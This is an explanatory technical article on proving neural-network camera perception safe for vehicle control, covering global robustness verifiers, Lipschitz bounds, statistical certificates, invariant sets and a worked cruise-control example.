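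The looseness compounds from layer to layer. When Δy ranges from −u to u, the limits allow Δx to be as large as u/2 even if Δy is 0. The next layer multiplies each of these errors by a weight and adds them up. Real differences partly cancel in this sum, but the errors never do, because the calculation takes the upper limit for neurons with positive weights and the lower limit for neurons with negative ones. In the toy network, h₁ and h₂ enter the output with opposite signs, yet their errors of 0.075 each still add up to 0.15. The next layer therefore starts with ranges that are too wide, which makes its own errors larger too.

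If every ReLU layer in a network overstated the difference by the same factor, the ratios in the table would imply a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 per layer for the digit networks and about 3 for the photograph networks. So depth can't fully explain the ratios. The smaller CIFAR-10 network has only one more ReLU layer than the deepest digit network, but its ratio is more than a hundred times larger. The weights must also matter a great deal, and training can change them.

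### Training a network to have a small bound

GROCET's bound consists of sums, products and simple choices between limits, so one can differentiate it with respect to the network's weights. Wang and colleagues add it to the training loss as a penalty, λ·R, where λ sets its strength and

R = (‖C‖₁δ + d) − (−‖A‖₁δ + b)

is the width of the certified range. R holds for all inputs and doesn't depend on the training images, so its cost is the same for a batch of ten images as for a batch of a thousand. They leave out splitting during training.

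They retrained two of the networks this way. Test accuracy on the digit network with two convolutional layers rose from 95.8 to 96.9 percent, and its bounds hardly changed. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the first bound fell from 848 to 55.8 and the second from 867 to 70.0, but test accuracy also fell, from 75.6 to 69.4 percent.

The experiment can't show that robustness itself caused the loss of six points, because the new penalty replaced a standard penalty on large weights, which discourages a network from memorizing its training images. Accuracy on the training images rose from 71.0 to 87.8 percent at the same time, and the paper suggests overfitting as the reason for the worse test result. The bound of 55.8 is also hard to judge, because the paper gives no attack lower bound for the retrained network. It is about 49 times the lower bound of the original network. Still, the two networks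 have the same layers and the same number of neurons, so the fifteenfold drop shows how much of the looseness came from the weights.

Results from newer training methods for local robustness show the loss of accuracy more clearly. For the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with such methods. At δ = 2/255, one of them classifies 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove 66.0 percent both correct and locally robust. For the same design trained for δ = 8/255, the corresponding figures are 57.2 percent and 35.5 percent.

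For a network that estimates a distance, the trade-off can be judged by the sum of the perturbation error and the accuracy error, because the safety proof uses that sum. Training that reduces the certified ε by half a metre but adds a metre of error on clean images increases the sum.

### Tighter answers for small sets of images

RaVeN, the 2024 verifier that tightens the 2022 limits with each neuron's own range, doesn't split neurons. Fukuda and colleagues built SABRE on top of it. SABRE runs RaVeN first, and if the bound is too loose to settle the question, it splits a neuron by the sign of its distance variable and works on the two cases separately. When the calculation produces a pair of images that seems to violate the property, SABRE runs the network on that pair to see whether the violation is real. (GROCET had split on the same sign in 2022, although the SABRE paper names a tool called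 RABBit as the only earlier one to use splitting for properties that compare several runs.)

SABRE's main new idea is how it picks which neuron to split. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem whose value gives a valid bound on the original. In SABRE's version, that value is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so the tool can estimate how much a split would help by recalculating a few terms instead of solving another linear program. When Fukuda and colleagues chose neurons at random instead, splitting settled 116 problems, down from 204.

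Their 817 test problems come from five groups of networks. ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, and the GTSRB network recognizes German traffic signs. Each problem is to determine whether a network is globally robust for a given δ and ε. The last column shows how much the better of two rival methods gained from the usual way of splitting neurons, by whether they are on or off in one copy of the network.

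| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Settled by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by on/off splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together settled 319 of the 817, or 39 percent. On traffic signs, the total was 42 of 117.

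CIFAR-10 is the exception. On/off splitting solved more problems there than SABRE at δ = 1/256 (16 against 5), but fewer at δ = 3/256 (4 against 8). Fukuda and colleagues point out that their CIFAR-10 network has far more neurons that can be either on or off. With a small δ the differences are already small, so halving their ranges gains little. SABRE is also incomplete, however long it runs. After it splits a distance variable, a triangle of possible values remains and there is nothing further to split at that neuron, whereas fixing a neuron as on or off in both copies makes its behaviour exactly linear.

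"Global" has a narrower meaning in these image tests than in the 2022 paper. The allowed images form a box around one seed image, and for the digits and photographs, each pixel can differ from the seed by at most 2 to 12 brightness steps out of 256. Both images in a pair can vary within that box, so the guarantee is stronger than local robustness around the seed, but it doesn't cover images outside the box. The ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs, instead use the operating ranges from the original benchmark.

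A small box is close to what the runtime question from the first section requires, which is a limit for the images just after the car's current one. The computation is too slow to run on board, though. The traffic-sign problems had time limits of 30 minutes to two hours each, and the simulated car takes a new image every tenth of a second.

Another SABRE experiment shows how quickly the number of neurons a verifier has to approximate grows as more inputs are perturbed. An average of 17 out of 2,068 neurons could switch when an eighth of the inputs were perturbed, compared with 406 when all of them were.

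### Proofs over a whole domain for confident answers

Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, covers a whole input domain and limits the claim in a different way. Any classifier that gives two different answers has a boundary between them, and two almost identical inputs on either side of it get different answers, so no such classifier can be globally robust in the plain sense. Athavale and colleagues therefore require two nearby inputs to get the same answer only if the network assigns each answer a probability above a threshold τ. An older, stricter version requires the same answer even if the network has high confidence in only one of the two.

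TwoSafe represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving along each of a list of directions by some multiple between −1 and 1. Linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, and each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative adds one direction to cover the approximation error. TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for the difference between the copies' values.

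The hard part is describing the pair of inputs at the start. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1. If both copies use the same directions, their inputs are always identical, and the proof misses every pair that matters. If they share no directions, the inputs can differ by as much as 1. TwoSafe uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and x̂ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃,

where each e lies between −1 and 1. The shared e₁ moves both inputs together, and e₂ and e₃ separate them by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that this describes exactly the allowed pairs. TwoSafe also splits problems along these directions, because cutting the input range at 0.5 would lose a pair such as 0.48 and 0.53.

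The largest network tested with TwoSafe recognizes human activities from 561 sensor readings and has 500 ReLUs in a single layer. Over the whole input range and with δ = 0.001, TwoSafe proved the confident-answer property at τ = 0.6 in 11 seconds. With δ = 0.01, it found a real violation at τ = 0.6, timed out at 0.7 and 0.8, and proved the property at 0.9. The tool it improves on had only handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs.

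Network size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty here too. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs in six layers took nearly two hours at τ = 0.6, while TwoSafe did not finish within the two-hour limit at τ = 0.6 or 0.7 on a network for sorting particle collisions with only 80 ReLUs. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which, according to the paper, also makes other verification problems easier.

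Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built the verifier VHAGaR in 2024 to find their classifier confidence threshold, described in the previous section. It encodes two copies of the network as a MILP and shrinks the search by identifying neurons that must behave alike in both. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between its upper and lower bounds on the threshold was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier global verifier.

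A distance estimate has no classes or confidence score, so neither restriction carries over to the car-following problem. The underlying calculation could carry over, because TwoSafe's zonotope for the difference bounds how far the output moves between two inputs, and this bound is the ε that a controller needs. Athavale and colleagues tested only classifiers.

### One constant for the whole network

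A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between its inputs. Knowing L gives a global bound, ε = Lδ, for every δ without running a verifier. The toy network's true constant is 2, so the bound for δ = 0.1 is 0.2, which is exact.

Every network of linear layers and ReLUs has such a constant, but finding it is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers takes little computation. When distance is measured by the largest change in any one coordinate, as it is for δ, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. The toy network's layers have constants 1.5 and 2, so the product is 3 and the bound is 0.3. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call this product typically far too pessimistic, because it assumes that the worst input for one layer is also the worst for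 the next.

GROCET without splitting is a more careful way to calculate such a constant. Halving δ halves every range and every error in the calculation, so GROCET's bound for the toy network is always 2.5δ. The certificate for the largest CIFAR-10 network amounts to a constant of 848,000, while the attack gives only a lower bound of 1,136 on the true constant.

The alternative is to fix the Lipschitz constant before training. Brau and colleagues review ten years of networks built like this, mostly for classification. These networks usually use Euclidean distance, for which a linear layer's constant is its largest singular value (the most it can stretch any input) and a ReLU's is 1. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network. A penalty can push the weights close to this condition, a formula can generate weights that always satisfy it, or the training steps can be restricted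 to the allowed set. An early and influential example is *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. It adds an output to a classifier that wins whenever the top class's lead is too small for the Lipschitz constant to guarantee the answer.

This approach has two drawbacks for a distance estimator. The first is that it measures input changes by Euclidean distance, which can grow with image size. If each of n pixel values changes by up to δ, the Euclidean distance can be as large as δ√n. For the 24-by-48 camera and δ = 2/255, that is 0.46, so a network with a constant of 1 and an output in metres would have a certified ε of 46 centimetres. For a 1920-by-1080 image, the same constant gives 19.6 metres. Larger images also differ more from each other in Euclidean distance, so a network for them could work with a smaller constant, but that is not guaranteed to offset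 the increase in ε.

A small Lipschitz constant also limits resolution. A network with a constant of 1 can't change its estimate by a metre unless the image changes by at least 1 in Euclidean distance. When a car is far away and fills only a few pixels, another metre of distance may change the image by much less. The network would then be wrong about some distances however well it was trained, so the bound would reduce the error from perturbations but increase the error on unperturbed images.

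Transformers, the design behind current language models, use attention layers, which weigh parts of the input against each other. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs are unbounded. They know of no transformer certified for perturbations comparable to those that convolutional networks withstand.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

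Statistical methods only need to run the network, so they work at almost any size, but a small chance of failure remains. NNV, a tool in the 2026 competition, includes a method based on conformal prediction, which uses the errors on a sample to predict how large later errors will be. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, NNV's developers say that this method scales better to large networks and inputs, but that its guarantees are only probabilistic. Randomized smoothing also gives probabilistic guarantees. It adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote among the answers. This certifies the voting system with high probability but gives no definite guarantee about the original network.

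Some of these methods also bound a different quantity. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a black-box measure that is quick to calculate. With high probability, it suggests an upper bound on the mean squared error over a data set for a given size of perturbation. An average can hide the worst-case error that a safety proof must bound. For example, an estimator that is perfect on 9,999 images and wrong by 10 metres on one has a mean squared error of only 0.01 square metres.

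Even a probabilistic limit on the worst error is hard to use in a proof that assumes the error never exceeds a budget. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so if each estimate had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the limit, about 36 would exceed it every hour. The controller might well tolerate most of these errors, but showing this requires a different kind of argument about the car.

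The competition has a small example of what sampling can miss. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimization, and reports that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. The organizers penalized two of its answers on the 21 problems from the first section about the distance to a generated picture of a vehicle, most likely because other tools found violations that it had missed. The two best verifiers settled 20 of the 21, proving 8 and finding real violations in 12.

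### How far the proofs are from the networks in vehicles

Local verifiers are the natural comparison because they have been worked on the most. α,β-CROWN, on which GROCET is modeled, combines backward bound propagation with splitting on a GPU. It won the 2026 verification competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its two developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second.

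The harder problems included 200 local robustness questions about two networks for CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes. The networks have up to 21 layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed these problems and left out images that a simple method could handle. With 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN resolved 160 of the 200, proving robustness in 127 and finding violations in 33. On the robustly trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and a larger photograph collection, the same tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 local problems, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

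Global proofs over a whole domain are well behind this. TwoSafe's activity network, with 561 inputs, 500 ReLUs and six outputs, has about 284,000 parameters, roughly a thirteenth of the larger CIFAR-100 network. GROCET reached a useful bound on 5,824 neurons and 784 pixels, and an unusable one on 6,352 neurons and 3,072 pixel values. (Neuron counts and parameter counts don't convert into each other directly, because convolutional neurons share weights.)

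Carmakers rarely publish the size of their perception networks, so public networks have to stand in for them. VGG-16, an image classifier that the competition uses to test large networks, has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 pixel values, about 490 times as many parameters and 268 times as many inputs as the activity network. Detecting objects is harder to verify than classifying a picture, and the competition's designers had to simplify their detection problem by replacing the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network and cutting the images to 52 by 52 pixels. A 1920-by-1080 colour image has 6.2 million values, about 2,000 times as many as a CIFAR image.

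The number of inputs alone doesn't determine whether a certificate is usable. The 2022 car-following network takes 3,456 values, slightly more than a CIFAR image, and its certificate was tight enough to use. It helped that the network had a single output and a simple scene to interpret. In 2026, a global certificate still depends on choosing a network that small or training a network to keep its bound low.

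## From an output bound to a safety proof for the vehicle

A certified ε limits how far a distance estimate can move when pixels change. To prove the vehicle safe, an engineer also has to turn ε into a limit on the gap between the estimate and the true distance, and then work out where the car can go when its controller acts on such estimates.

### Splitting the estimation error

From here on, x is the vehicle's state, as is usual in control theory, and I is a camera image. Let d be the true distance, I the clean image of the scene and Î the disturbed image that the network F receives. The state estimation error is F(Î) − d. Adding and subtracting F(I) splits it into two parts:

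F(Î) − d = [F(Î) − F(I)] + [F(I) − d].

The first bracket is the perturbation error and the second is the accuracy error. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes (the triangle inequality), so

|F(Î) − d| ≤ |F(Î) − F(I)| + |F(I) − d|.

If I and Î both lie in the input domain and no pixel differs by more than δ, global robustness limits the first term to ε. The second term needs a separate limit c, because global robustness does not constrain it. The error budget is then η = c + ε.

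Suppose the true gap is 20 metres, and the perception model estimates 20.3 metres from the clean image and 20.5 from the disturbed one. Of the 0.5-metre error, 0.3 comes from the model's inaccuracy and 0.2 from the disturbance. A disturbance in the other direction would have cancelled part of the inaccuracy, but a worst-case budget must allow for the two errors adding up.

Wang and colleagues wrote in their 2021 paper that finding c is very challenging in general. An engineer can't neglect c in practice, because it took up more than half of the budget in the 2022 cruise-control case.

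### The error as a disturbance

A common model of a vehicle near its normal operating point is linear:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k).

Here k counts control steps. The matrix A describes how the state would develop on its own over one step, B describes the effect of the control signal u, and w collects influences outside the car's control, such as speed changes of the car ahead. A linear controller multiplies the state by a fixed gain K. It has only the estimate x + e, where e is the estimation error, so u = K(x + e) and

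x(k+1) = (A + BK)·x(k) + BK·e(k) + w(k).

The first term describes how a car with perfect perception behaves. The camera and the network appear only in the second term, and the only fact about them that the proof uses is which values e can take. The proof therefore holds for any perception system whose error stays within η. An engineer who retrains the network has to recompute ε and c, but can keep the rest of the proof if the new budget is no larger.

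A deliberately simple car shows the sizes involved. Let x be the gap minus its target, in metres, and let the controller set the difference between the two cars' speeds directly. Over a tenth of a second, a speed difference u changes the gap by 0.1u, so A = 1 and B = 0.1. With K = −2, a car that is one metre too far back closes in at 2 metres per second. Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most η = 0.5 metres and the car ahead changes the gap by at most 0.05 metres per step. Then

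x(k+1) = 0.8·x(k) − 0.2·e(k) + w(k),

and a wrong estimate moves the car by at most 0.1 metres in one step.

### Reachable sets for a limited time

Let X(k) be the set of all states the car can be in after k steps, E the set of possible errors and W the set of possible disturbances. The next set follows from

X(k+1) = (A + BK)X(k) ⊕ BK·E ⊕ W.

The Minkowski sum P ⊕ Q contains every value p + q with p from P and q from Q. For intervals around zero, the limits add. In two dimensions, the sum is the area Q covers as its origin moves over every point of P.

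If the simple car starts anywhere within a metre of its target, X(0) = [−1, 1]. Multiplying by 0.8 gives [−0.8, 0.8]. The errors add [−0.1, 0.1] and the disturbances add [−0.05, 0.05], so

X(1) = [−0.8, 0.8] ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1] ⊕ [−0.05, 0.05] = [−0.95, 0.95].

The next two sets extend to 0.91 and 0.878. If no set up to step T contains an unsafe state, the car is safe at each of those steps.

The recursion itself adds no pessimism for this model, because each state in X(k) can be reached by some permitted sequence of errors and disturbances. The worst sequence is a steady bias. If the distance estimate is always half a metre too long, the car settles half a metre too close, and a steady disturbance from the car ahead brings it another 0.25 metres closer. Random errors that change sign would reduce the gap much less.

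### Robust invariant sets for unlimited time

A proof made at design time can't stop after a fixed number of steps. It uses a robust invariant set, a set S inside the safe set with the property that

(A + BK)S ⊕ BK·E ⊕ W lies within S.

A car that starts in S is still in S one step later, and by the same reasoning at every step after that.

The safe set itself is often not invariant. If a car is at the smallest permitted gap and still closing in on the car ahead, it will leave the safe set a moment later, whatever its controller does. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) distinguished the two sets for a cruise controller in *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*. They used the invariant set to decide when the controller could skip a step and save fuel.

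One way to find such a set is to start with the safe set, remove every state from which some permitted error or disturbance leads outside it in one step, and repeat the test on the smaller set that remains. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, show that once a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the largest robust invariant set. They also warn that the procedure may never end.

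The other way works outwards from the target. Let D = BK·E ⊕ W be the set of all pushes that one step can bring. A push from one step ago has since passed through A + BK once, one from two steps ago twice, and so on. For a stable system, all of them together fill the smallest robust invariant set. The 2020 paper by Huang and colleagues uses a finite version,

α(D ⊕ (A + BK)D ⊕ … ⊕ (A + BK)ⁿD),

where the factor α, slightly above 1 when n is large, makes up for the terms left out. Their D contained only outside disturbances, but the formula is the same once it includes the estimation error.

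For the simple car, D is [−0.15, 0.15] and the sum is 0.15 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.75. If the gap may deviate from its target by up to one metre, the safe set is [−1, 1], which contains the smallest invariant set, [−0.75, 0.75]. The largest invariant set within the safe set is the whole safe set, because a car one metre off target is at most 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95 metres off one step later.

If the error budget doubles to one metre, D becomes [−0.25, 0.25] and the smallest invariant set extends to 1.25 metres, beyond the safe limit. Working inwards from 1 metre, the remaining set shrinks to 0.94, 0.86, 0.76, 0.64, 0.49, 0.30 and 0.06 metres, and is empty after the eighth round. Each round corresponds to one time step, so even a car that starts exactly on target can be outside its limits after eight steps, or 0.8 seconds. A reachable-set proof for seven steps from the same start would succeed,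 so a proof over a short horizon can miss a problem that computing an invariant set would find.

Wang and Axehill prove that the example is typical. For a stable linear system with limited disturbances and a safe set that includes its boundary, a robust invariant set exists within the safe set exactly when the smallest one fits there. If it doesn't fit, a better search won't find one, so the engineer has to reduce the error, change the controller or relax the safety limits. Failure means that some sequence of errors within the budget is dangerous, though the network may never produce it.

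### A DC motor with four controllers

Wang and colleagues tested the reachable-set method in 2021 on an electric motor. The state is the shaft speed and the current, which must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Every 20 milliseconds, a controller sets the voltage from estimates of both. Each estimate starts at 0.45 and can be off by up to 0.05, and disturbances of up to 0.05 act on the equations for speed and current. They compared four controller gains K. All four controllers are stable, meaning that the speed and current always return to zero when there are no errors or disturbances.

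Over 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, the method proved three of the controllers safe, but not controller 2, with K = [1.9249, −0.2608]. In the paper's equations, the current changes at a rate of −0.02 × speed − 2 × current + 2 × voltage. With both estimates at 0.45, controller 2 applies a voltage of 0.75. If the true current is already 0.5, which the error permits, it rises at a rate of about 0.49 and passes 0.509 within one step. Stability doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the current eventually comes down. The danger is therefore real, and a tighter calculation would not remove it.

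In a second experiment, they kept controller 1 and varied the error from 0.02 to 0.15. They could prove safety for errors up to 0.05 but not for errors of 0.1 or more, and suggested that such an analysis could help choose a perception network.

However, the threshold depends more on the starting point than on the controller. An estimate of 0.45 with an error of 0.1 allows a true value of 0.55, so the motor may be outside its limits before the controller acts. Applying the recursion to the paper's numbers shows that the whole set is back below 0.48 one step later and stays within the limits. The same controller tolerates much larger errors if the motor starts near zero. Speeds within ±0.06 and currents within ±0.47 form a robust invariant set even for an error of 0.4. A figure for the largest tolerable error is therefore hard to interpret without the starting states.

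The motor study involved no camera or perception network. Wang and colleagues tested their calculation for networks separately, on images of digits. They said they kept the two apart because they lacked suitable examples and their methods had limited efficiency.

### The questions posed in 2021

The same paper divides the task into problems by what is fixed and what is unknown. In the runtime and design-time questions from the first section, the network, the controller and δ are fixed.

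A third problem is to find how large δ may be. It has two parts, and the first, which concerns only the controller, is to find the largest error budget η that still permits a proof. In the simple car, the smallest invariant set extends to (0.2η + 0.05)/0.2 metres, and keeping this at or below 1 metre gives η ≤ 0.75. With several state variables there is no single largest error, because more error in one may leave room for less in another. *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets*, a 2023 paper, handles this by searching for a disturbance set with the greatest coverage that still keeps a linear system within its constraints.

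The second part, which concerns only the network, is to find the largest δ that keeps the output within the budget. Wang and colleagues propose a binary search over δ, bounding the output at each value tried. When the certified bound grows in proportion to δ, as GROCET's does without splitting, a single division is enough. Suppose the accuracy error takes up 0.3 of the 0.75 metres and the certificate gives ε = 0.15 at δ = 2/255. The remaining 0.45 metres is three times ε, so δ can be as large as 6/255. Because the certificate overstates ε, the true limit may be higher.

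The remaining problems concern design. One can look for a controller that suits a given network, a network that suits a given controller, or both together. The simple car shows how far the controller alone can help. If its gain is K = −g, with g between 0 and 10, the smallest invariant set reaches out to η + 0.5/g metres. Raising g from 2 to 5 increases the tolerable error from 0.75 to 0.9 metres. But no gain brings the first term below η, because the car can't hold its gap more precisely than it measures it. (A real car also can't change speed instantly, which limits g.)

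*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) starts with the controller's invariant set, which engineers have already proved for the system with perfect perception. It then constructs a stand-in for the perception system that maps each state to a set of possible outputs, chosen so that the invariant still holds. The stand-in serves as a specification for the network, and it can allow larger errors in states where they do less harm.

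### A bound for each image or one for all

The runtime and design-time questions require different bounds on the network. At runtime, the car has an actual image Î and the clean image is within δ of it, so a local bound around Î covers the perturbation error at that moment.

Bounds for a single image are often much tighter than a global one. In the 2021 study on digits, Wang and colleagues let every pixel change by 0.01 and bounded the change in output of a small network trained to give 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones. Averaged over 100 test images, the bounds were −0.10 and 0.11. For the worst image they were −0.25 and 0.29, a range about two and a half times as wide. A global bound has to cover that image and every worse one in the domain, so it is much wider than the bound a runtime check would compute for an ordinary image.

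Such checks have the drawbacks that Wang and colleagues raised in 2022. They are too slow for most cars to run on board, and they don't cover future images, although the recursion needs error sets for those too. A bound over a set of images around the current one helps only if every state in the reachable set would produce an image within that set.

Checking this requires a model of what the camera shows in each state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes attempts to build such a model with image-generating networks. Some of these networks have extra inputs without physical meaning, for which a verifier has to allow wide ranges. The verifier then covers far more images than the camera would produce, and the reachable sets grow uncontrollably.

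A global bound needs no such model, and calculating it can take hours if this is done once, before the car ships. Safety at runtime then depends only on the state having started in the invariant set. Because the car's estimate of its state can be off by up to η, the car must check that every state within η of the estimate lies in the set. One can also combine the two approaches by using the offline ε in a reachable-set recursion that starts from the current estimate. This takes only a few matrix operations per step for a small linear model, and it may prove safety in a particular situation even when no invariant set exists.

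With a global bound, the worst image anywhere sets the error for every state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead divides the state space into regions, each with its own error bound, and chooses the regions so that the reachable set grows as little as possible. The paper tests this method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its bounds are statistical, but the recursion would work the same way with certified bounds for each region.

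### Nonlinear dynamics and neural controllers

The calculations so far are valid only if both the vehicle and the controller are linear. Tyres, steering and air resistance behave nonlinearly, and many newer controllers are neural networks. Reachability for general nonlinear systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case, so the available tools compute sets of reachable states that are larger than the true ones.

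The most obvious approach, bounding the controller's output over the current set of states and feeding that range into the vehicle model, can greatly overestimate where the car might be, because using only the range ignores how the output depends on the state. This happens with the simple car even without errors or disturbances. For x between −1 and 1, the speed difference u lies between −2 and 2. Adding 0.1u to x as if the two were independent gives [−1.2, 1.2] after one step and [−1.44, 1.44] after two. The car is actually always within 0.8 metres after one step, because the controller closes the gap when it is too large.

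*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) replaces the neural controller with a polynomial in the state, plus a limit on how far the two can differ, so each control signal stays linked to the state that caused it. It then computes flowpipes, sets that enclose every possible path of the system over a short time. Fitting one polynomial to the whole network becomes impractical beyond a few inputs. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) therefore builds the approximation layer by layer and tracks the leftover errors in symbolic form, which slows their growth. Both tools cover a limited number of control steps.

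Perception errors make this harder. A nonlinear controller π computes π(x + e), so the error is no longer a separate term. Bounding |π(x + e) − π(x)| over all states and all errors up to η can separate it again. This is another global robustness bound, with η in the role of δ, and it is much easier to compute for a controller with a handful of inputs than for a camera network. POLAR's method also gains precision by expressing each later state as a function of the starting state. This works when the starting state determines all later states, but perception adds a new unknown at every step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead includes the estimation error in the closed-loop system and applies an established method for computing reachable sets of nonlinear systems.

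Invariant sets are also hard to find. Chen and colleagues describe a method that divides the state space into small regions, approximates the neural controller in each region by a polynomial with limited error, and solves an optimization problem to find an invariant set for the resulting system.

The size of the system remains the main obstacle. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested six tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for systems with neural controllers. Their own tool, CLIPPER, proved a cruise-control problem with six state variables and 50 steps in half a second. It certified six of the eight problems whose requirements hold, but no tool could handle the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, or the spacecraft docking problem, which has four. All of these controllers receive the state as a short list of numbers. The cruise-control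 study of 2022 had a camera in the loop but avoided the other difficulties because its vehicle model and controller were both linear.

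## A complete example: cruise control with a camera

In the last part of their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues analyzed the safety of a simulated car that follows another using a camera, a small perception network and a linear controller. They concluded that the car always stays safe if no pixel value is off by more than two brightness steps. The conclusion holds by a narrow margin, and the paper gives almost every number behind it, so a reader can redo the final step.

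### Two cars in a simulator

The cars drive in Webots, an open-source robot simulator. It combines rigid-body physics with realistic models of colour cameras, according to *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026). Every 100 milliseconds, the rear car takes a 24-by-48-pixel picture. A network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on 100,000 images captured in advance, estimates the distance to the car ahead from this picture.

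The rear car counts as safe while this distance is between 0.5 and 1.9 and its speed is between 0.1 and 0.7. Falling too far behind therefore also counts as unsafe, although it can't cause a collision. The speed of the car ahead varies at random between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper gives no units, but if they are metres and metres per second, the highest permitted speed is about half a walking pace. The cruise controller that Huang and colleagues studied in 2020 kept distances between 120 and 180 at speeds between 25 and 55, but it received these values directly, without a camera.

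The controller computes the acceleration u from the estimated distance and the car's own speed:

u = 0.3617 × (estimated distance − 1.2) − 0.8582 × (speed − 0.4).

At a distance of 1.2 and a speed of 0.4, the car neither accelerates nor brakes. If the network overestimates the distance by 0.1, the acceleration rises by 0.036, which adds only 0.0036 to the speed in one step.

The formula doesn't contain the speed of the car ahead. If that car drives steadily at 0.6, the rear car has to settle at 0.6 with zero acceleration. The second term then contributes −0.8582 × 0.2, so the distance has to be 0.474 above 1.2 to cancel it. Behind a car that drives steadily at 0.2, the distance settles 0.474 below 1.2, at 0.726. So even with perfect perception, the deviation reaches about two thirds of the permitted 0.7 in both cases.

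### The error budget

Wang and colleagues allowed every pixel value to change by up to δ = 2/255. Their coupled-copies method then gave a certified ε of 0.0568 for the distance estimate. For the accuracy error they took the network's largest error on their image dataset, 0.0730, which is a measurement and not a proved limit. The error budget is the sum:

0.0730 + 0.0568 = 0.1298.

The paper assumes that the car measures its own speed exactly. It doesn't give the number of neurons, the certification time or an attack lower bound for this network.

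To find out how much error the controller tolerates, they computed a robust invariant set, which is a set of states the car can't leave. They report that the car always stays safe if the distance error is within ±0.14. Since 0.1298 is smaller than 0.14, they declared the system safe.

### Recomputing the tolerance

The paper doesn't give the invariant set or the steps that led to 0.14, but it contains enough information to recompute the tolerance. The following calculation is not from the paper.

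Let g be the distance minus 1.2, s the rear car's speed minus 0.4, and r the speed of the car ahead minus 0.4. Let e be the error in the distance estimate. Over one step of a tenth of a second, the model is

g(k+1) = g(k) − 0.1·s(k) − 0.005·u(k) + 0.1·r(k) + w_d(k)

s(k+1) = s(k) + 0.1·u(k) + w_v(k)

u(k) = 0.3617·(g(k) + e(k)) − 0.8582·s(k).

The terms w_d and w_v represent the errors in the linear equations' description of the simulated car. Wang and colleagues estimated from simulation runs that w_d stays within 0.0005 and w_v within 0.00003.

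These equations differ from the printed ones only in the term for the speed difference r, which the paper multiplies by 1 instead of 0.1. With a factor of 1, a car ahead that is faster by 0.2 would pull away by 0.2 in a tenth of a second, which is ten times too far. Behind a car that held a speed of 0.6, the distance would settle about 4.7 above its target, and no proof could succeed. The cruise model in the 2020 paper by Huang and colleagues multiplies the speed difference by the 0.1-second step, so the 1 is almost certainly a misprint. The printed term also has the wrong sign, but this makes no difference because r ranges equally far in both directions.

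In a linear model, the effects of separate disturbances add up. Suppose the car ahead is faster by 0.2 for a single step, which pushes the distance up by 0.02. The rear car gradually corrects this but overshoots, so the effect on the distance is positive for 55 steps, slightly negative for the next 73, and then fades away. The worst case is the sum of the sizes of these effects, ignoring their signs, because the car ahead could have been slow during exactly those steps whose effect has turned negative. This sum is 26.8 times the push in one step, compared with 23.7 times for a constant push, where the signs count.

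The same sum for each kind of disturbance gives the largest possible deviations of the distance and the speed:

| Source | Largest size | Effect on distance | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car ahead | ±0.2 | 0.535 | 0.217 |
| Errors of the linear model | 0.0005 and 0.00003 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Error in the distance estimate | ±0.1298 | 0.141 | 0.075 |
| Total | | 0.690 | 0.298 |
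| Limit | | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both totals are below their limits, so the smallest robust invariant set fits inside the safe set, and the paper's conclusion is correct for this model.

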